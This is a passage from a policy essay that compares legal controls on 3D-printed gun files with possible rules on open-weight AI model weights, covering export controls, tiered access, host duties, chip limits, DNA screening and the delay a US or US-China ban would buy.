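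An uncertain risk is not necessarily negligible. A government that thought the starting case and zero added risk equally likely should use their average, 0.05% a year, which is still more than twice the level at which the two rules save the same number of lives. But the same reasoning could justify restricting almost anything that someone connects with a tiny chance of catastrophe, so it is persuasive only with separate evidence that the chance is real. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would be valuable because it could provide that evidence.

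The last row of the table may matter even more. Even a gun rule with gaps can save lives by discouraging impulsive or careless people, who commit some of the shootings. A biological attack would take much more skill and patience, and the few people capable of one would also be among the best at getting around a rule. If a restriction on weights stopped 90% of casual users but none of those people, it would prevent almost none of the expected deaths.

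The calculation also leaves out what legitimate users would lose every year, whether or not anyone was planning an attack. They would lose much less under a narrow rule that covered only models for which there is strong evidence of dangerous biological ability than under a general ban on large open-weight models.

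## Which gun controls would work on model weights

Governments know which few companies can train a frontier model, which gives officials trying to keep a dangerous model out of circulation an advantage they never had with gun files. That advantage mostly disappears once a company publishes the weights, so a rule on weights has its best chance of working before release. Most of the gun measures, however, came after the files were public.

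| Gun measure | Counterpart for models | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Export control of some published gun files | Export control of some published weights | Developers and others who post weights |
| New Jersey's distribution crime | A crime of giving certain weights to unlicensed people | Anyone who passes on a copy |
| Thingiverse's screening | Duties on model hosts | Platforms and cloud companies |
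| Printer blocking | Limits built into AI chips | Chip makers and data centres |
| Federal rule on kits and frames | Control of physical inputs such as synthetic DNA | Suppliers |
| Bans on possessing gun files | A ban on possessing certain models | Users |

### How weights differ from gun files

A company that trains frontier models needs investors, chips and a lot of electricity, so a government can pressure it in ways that would not have worked on the volunteers who tested the Urutau. A reader of Open Source Defense's newsletter regretted that such costs leave Anthropic and OpenAI "very, very vulnerable to pressure". American officials have much less power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

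A pistol frame is useful only for making a pistol, so a legislature can define a gun file by the object it produces. The same model weights can summarise a hospital's records or search a company's network for weaknesses, so a rule on weights has to measure what a model can do or use a rough substitute such as size. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded language models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, so a rule covering all of them would treat a small writing assistant like a frontier system.

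Hardware is a bigger obstacle for models than for guns, at least at first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to a listing that puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 550 gigabytes, needing 18 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would rent computers instead, and the rental company would have their payment details. A home 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars and leaves no such record of what its owner makes.

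This obstacle shrinks with time. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on a personal device. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Small models usually lack the newest abilities of large ones, so expensive hardware delays access to those abilities but doesn't prevent it permanently.

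### Export control after publication

Commerce could amend the exemption for published material, as it did for gun files, so that weights with certain dangerous abilities stayed under export control even after someone posted them. An American developer would then need a licence to release such a model publicly. Most American AI companies would probably obey, since they have far more to lose than an anonymous gun designer.

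The gun-file exception covers only files that are ready for a machine to use, and a similar test for weights would be easy to avoid. Developers often publish a modified model as an adapter, a small file of changes that the user applies to a base model. An adapter does nothing by itself, like a gun file that needs one more conversion. Commerce would need a rule that covers dangerous adapters but not the many harmless ones.

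Export control would also repeat the old problem of cutting off Americans. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns that developers would have to check users' identities, which would end open access. It also warns that the controls would do little about misuse in the United States. A developer could offer downloads only to verified Americans, but any of them could upload a copy.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Before release, the developer is an obvious chokepoint. After release, a government would do better to control the supply of chips than to pursue copies of the weights.

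### Rules before release

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for withholding the most dangerous weights. They want states to keep these weights from terrorists, as states already try to do with the materials for weapons of mass destruction. The comparison works well while the weights sit on a company's computers, where guards and good security can protect them, but badly after publication, because people can then download the weights, unlike physical materials such as uranium.

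Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose tiers of access to AI models. AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and test models against them. Developers could publish most models openly, but models above a threshold would go only to approved researchers, as the UK Biobank's medical data does. Researchers would study some of these models in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

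Letting approved researchers use a model in a sandbox is safer than letting them download its weights. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. A single leaked copy can be duplicated for anyone who wants the model, whereas leaked patient records help few people and the biologist who leaks them risks a career. New Jersey's exception for licensed gunmakers has the same weakness, although gun files are rarely worth stealing.

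Setting the thresholds would be hard even within a single subject such as biological misuse. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on it. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised biological design tools and found no immediate ability to produce a pandemic pathogen. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance. A regulator who read only one report might test the wrong kind of model.

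In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, proposes allowing the publication of model weights by default. He wants separate duties for developers, hosts, product builders and users, much as the law makes carmakers, drivers and bars responsible for different parts of road safety. Under his proposal, a government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition.

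Buytaert's test is a sensible guard against bans that only move users to another country's model. But it depends on evidence, and if developers can decide how thoroughly to check their models, those who check least will find the least reason to hold back. The test therefore needs compulsory examinations before release, at least for the few models large enough to raise the question of whether to restrict them. Buytaert accepts that developers should have a duty to test their models.

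Gomes objects that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western law unless governments offer a supervised alternative. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers ignore inconvenient rules, but weaker evidence about attackers, who would avoid supervision even if a supervised alternative were free. The objection is strongest for countries that cannot train their own models, because they would lose a useful technology through a rule they had no part in making.

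Gomes also points out that researchers have removed safeguards both from open-weight models and from hosted models that the provider let customers fine-tune. Limiting releases would not prevent people from doing this to hosted models. But the provider can inspect the customer's training data and test the fine-tuned model, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

### A distribution crime

New Jersey's approach would make it a crime to give certain weights to anyone who lacks a licence. It could deter a company's staff from leaking a model and would let prosecutors charge a person who knowingly sold a version with its safeguards removed. It would do little about anonymous uploads from abroad.

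The definition would be harder to write than New Jersey's. A jury can find out whether a file will program a printer to make a gun part, but a student who shares a modified model has no practical way to learn whether it could help a trained biologist. The expert tests that might answer that question cost far more than the student spent on the model. A criminal law that depended on the answer would frighten cautious people and invite a challenge for vagueness.

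Legislators could avoid this by naming models that an agency had already tested, then covering anything derived from them. But proving where a modified model came from is sometimes difficult, and a threshold based on training compute would miss important changes. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Gomes notes that removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than the amount that would give the modifier duties under the EU's rules.

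### Duties on model hosts

Platforms could check uploads against a list of dangerous models. Hash matching would be as easy to defeat as it is with gun files, because even a little further training changes a model's hash.

Removing a large model from Hugging Face would inconvenience users more than removing a pistol design from Thingiverse did, because the model is much larger. Almost any website can store a gun file, while a 550-gigabyte model takes about 12 hours to download at 100 megabits a second and is expensive to serve to thousands of people. File-sharing networks would still carry the model, and ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba, could also host it.

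The most useful duty to place on hosts would be a delay before publication, since Thingiverse's quick removal of the Liberator did not stop people from copying it. A host could hold any very large new model until its developer supplied test results, and publish the millions of small ones without review. Hosts cannot test everything themselves. Some scan uploads for malicious code with tools such as Guardian, which Özcan and colleagues describe, but these tools look for attacks on the user's computer and would not reveal whether a model could provide dangerous information about biological viruses.

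Buytaert would make hosts responsible for showing where a model came from and for the integrity of its files. That would help an honest company avoid a tampered copy but would not stop a criminal who wanted one. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could do more, because they can see accounts and unusual use. Stout, who opposes most export controls, also thinks firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

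Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A rule based on the developer's nationality would be easy to enforce against American hosts. But it would also remove harmless models, leave equally capable American ones in place, and send some customers to hosts abroad, where American investigators would find it harder to get records.

### Limits built into chips

Hardware blocking is more promising for AI chips than for 3D printers, because a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced chips. Gomes favours chips that can perform attestation, which means producing a trustworthy record of what they are running. A government could require such records for large training runs and have the chips limit any large job that lacks one. Data centres are also less likely than 3D-printing hobbyists to replace the software that controls their machines.

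Detecting a user's purpose would be as hard for a chip as it is for a printer. A chip might confirm that an approved model was running, but not whether the user was defending a network or attacking it. A stricter system could block any model without an official signature. Whoever issued the signatures would then decide what software everyone could use, which would extend the EFF's fears about printer makers to a much more important machine.

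There are also many ways around limits built into chips. In December 2025, according to Gomes, the Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months. Older chips and ordinary computers would not have the limits at all. Hardware limits would therefore be most useful against the training of new frontier models, which needs thousands of chips in one place for months. They could slow a foreign developer that ignored American publishing rules, but they would barely affect a person who already had a small model.

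### Synthetic DNA and other physical inputs

The federal kit rule worked better than the controls on gun files partly because companies had to ship a physical product. Making a virus from its genetic sequence also usually requires a physical product, synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can check customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that did both.

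Screening has several advantages over restricting weights. It works whichever model the customer used, including a Chinese one, and even if the customer used none. It raises no serious free-speech question and would not affect a hospital that runs an open-weight model.

DNA screening also shares some weaknesses with the gun rules. A requirement tied to federal funding doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a buyer refused by many careful suppliers can still order from a careless one. Altered sequences may be harder to recognise, as altered gun parts are. Desktop machines that make DNA could weaken screening as home printing weakened the kit rules, unless the machines' manufacturers build in similar checks. Still, a DNA screener looks for a limited set of biological hazards, which is easier than deciding whether a bracket belongs to a pistol.

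Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck. The attacker needs a computer and a badly protected target, so the closest substitute for screening is to secure the target. Controlling physical inputs therefore suits the danger that could kill the most people, but does nothing about cyberattacks, the danger for which there is already direct evidence of misuse.

### A possession offence

A ban on possessing powerful general-purpose weights would be a bad rule. It would immediately turn hospitals, students and companies into offenders, and police would have even more trouble finding the few dangerous users than they have with gun files. In the Australian and Canadian gun cases, border officers intercepted suspicious goods, but someone who runs a model on a computer they already own may never order anything suspicious.

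A possession offence can work for models made to produce sexual images of children. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for that purpose. The maximum sentence was five years, the same as under Britain's law on templates for printed guns. In November 2025 the government proposed exempting authorised testers, so that developers and child-protection groups could check whether a model could produce such images.

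The offence covers only models "made or adapted" for abuse, so an ordinary image model stays legal even if somebody could misuse it. A version trained for abuse is illegal even before it produces a picture, and almost nobody except the testers has a legitimate reason to own one. People can still obtain the original model and adapt it, so the offence probably does more to help convict people whom police find through other evidence than to reduce the supply of abusive versions.

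This approach would work less well for weapons. A model trained on dangerous pathogens could also help a vaccine laboratory, and a model adapted for breaking into networks is a normal tool for security testers. A fair offence would need something like Canada's purpose requirement, but prosecutors who could prove a harmful purpose could often already charge the person with preparing an attack.

### How much delay a ban would buy

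*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers 2026, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Even if the United States could make its own developers obey a ban perfectly, the effect would still depend on what other countries published.

Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by finding the first public hosted model to match an open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

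A user who does not care where a model comes from would choose Kimi over Ergo even without a ban, so an American-only ban would not delay that user. It would hurt people who avoid Chinese models, such as American government contractors, most of whom are not the people it is meant to stop.

Raschka's dates also cast some doubt on the June order against Fable 5. Less than five months after Commerce told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to the model, anyone abroad could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the general index. But the index does not measure hacking ability, which was the government's concern, so Fable 5 may have kept a lead in hacking for longer.

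The next table shows, for different figures, how much later an indifferent user would get a given ability because of a ban. It assumes that the best open model from any third country is 12 months behind the hosted frontier.

| Case | Best Chinese open model | Best American open model without a ban | Delay from an American-only ban | Eventual delay if both countries stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | None | 9 months |
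| American open models take the lead | 6 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months | 9 months |
| An American company publishes its best hosted model | 3 months behind | Level | 3 months | 12 months |
| The same release, judged on hacking ability | 6 to 7 months behind | Level | 6 to 7 months | 12 months |

The last row is based on an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and on the assumption that this estimate describes the best Chinese model. Hedlin cites a range of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute in July. If those figures are right, defenders would gain about half a year from a ban that stopped an American company from giving away its best model. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, if someone uses the time to do so. However, companies rarely want to give away their best models, so the ban would usually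 have no effect.

Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a general lag of about 4.4 months and cites Epoch AI's average of four. Using 4.4 months instead of three for the Chinese model would leave the first row's answer at zero, because Kimi would still be ahead of Ergo. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the period that produced it. The gap also changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared.

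Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would lengthen both the American and Chinese lags, so it would not strengthen the case for an American-only ban.

### What an agreement with China would change

If China and the United States both agreed to stop publishing their strongest models, nothing would change on the first day, because people would keep their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models would then fall further behind hosted ones as the hosted models improved and nobody published replacements. Under the table's assumptions, this added delay would level off at nine months, when developers in other countries caught up with Kimi. If those developers were only six months behind the frontier, it would level off at three months. France, Japan and other countries with capable developers would have good reason to ask for a say in the agreement.

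Such an agreement would be easier to check than one covering missiles or most other arms, which governments can hide, because a developer who offers weights to the public has to disclose where to find them. A government that wanted to cheat would be more likely to let weights leak, which it could then blame on hackers.

China has not settled its own position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability" in a July speech. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a Chinese company might need permission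 for some first releases, even if officials usually gave it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

Hedlin would respond to China's lead by making safer American open-weight models a national priority. Better American models might win over companies and universities that now use Chinese ones, but not attackers, who can choose whichever model is most capable and easiest to strip of its safeguards.

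In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, so they have somewhere to discuss limits. Both also fear AI that can hack. China's ministry said its controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, and the American review of new models concentrates on hacking. An agreement covering only hacking ability would not affect most open-weight models. It would need a test that both sides accepted, but in October the American government was still keeping its testing framework secret.
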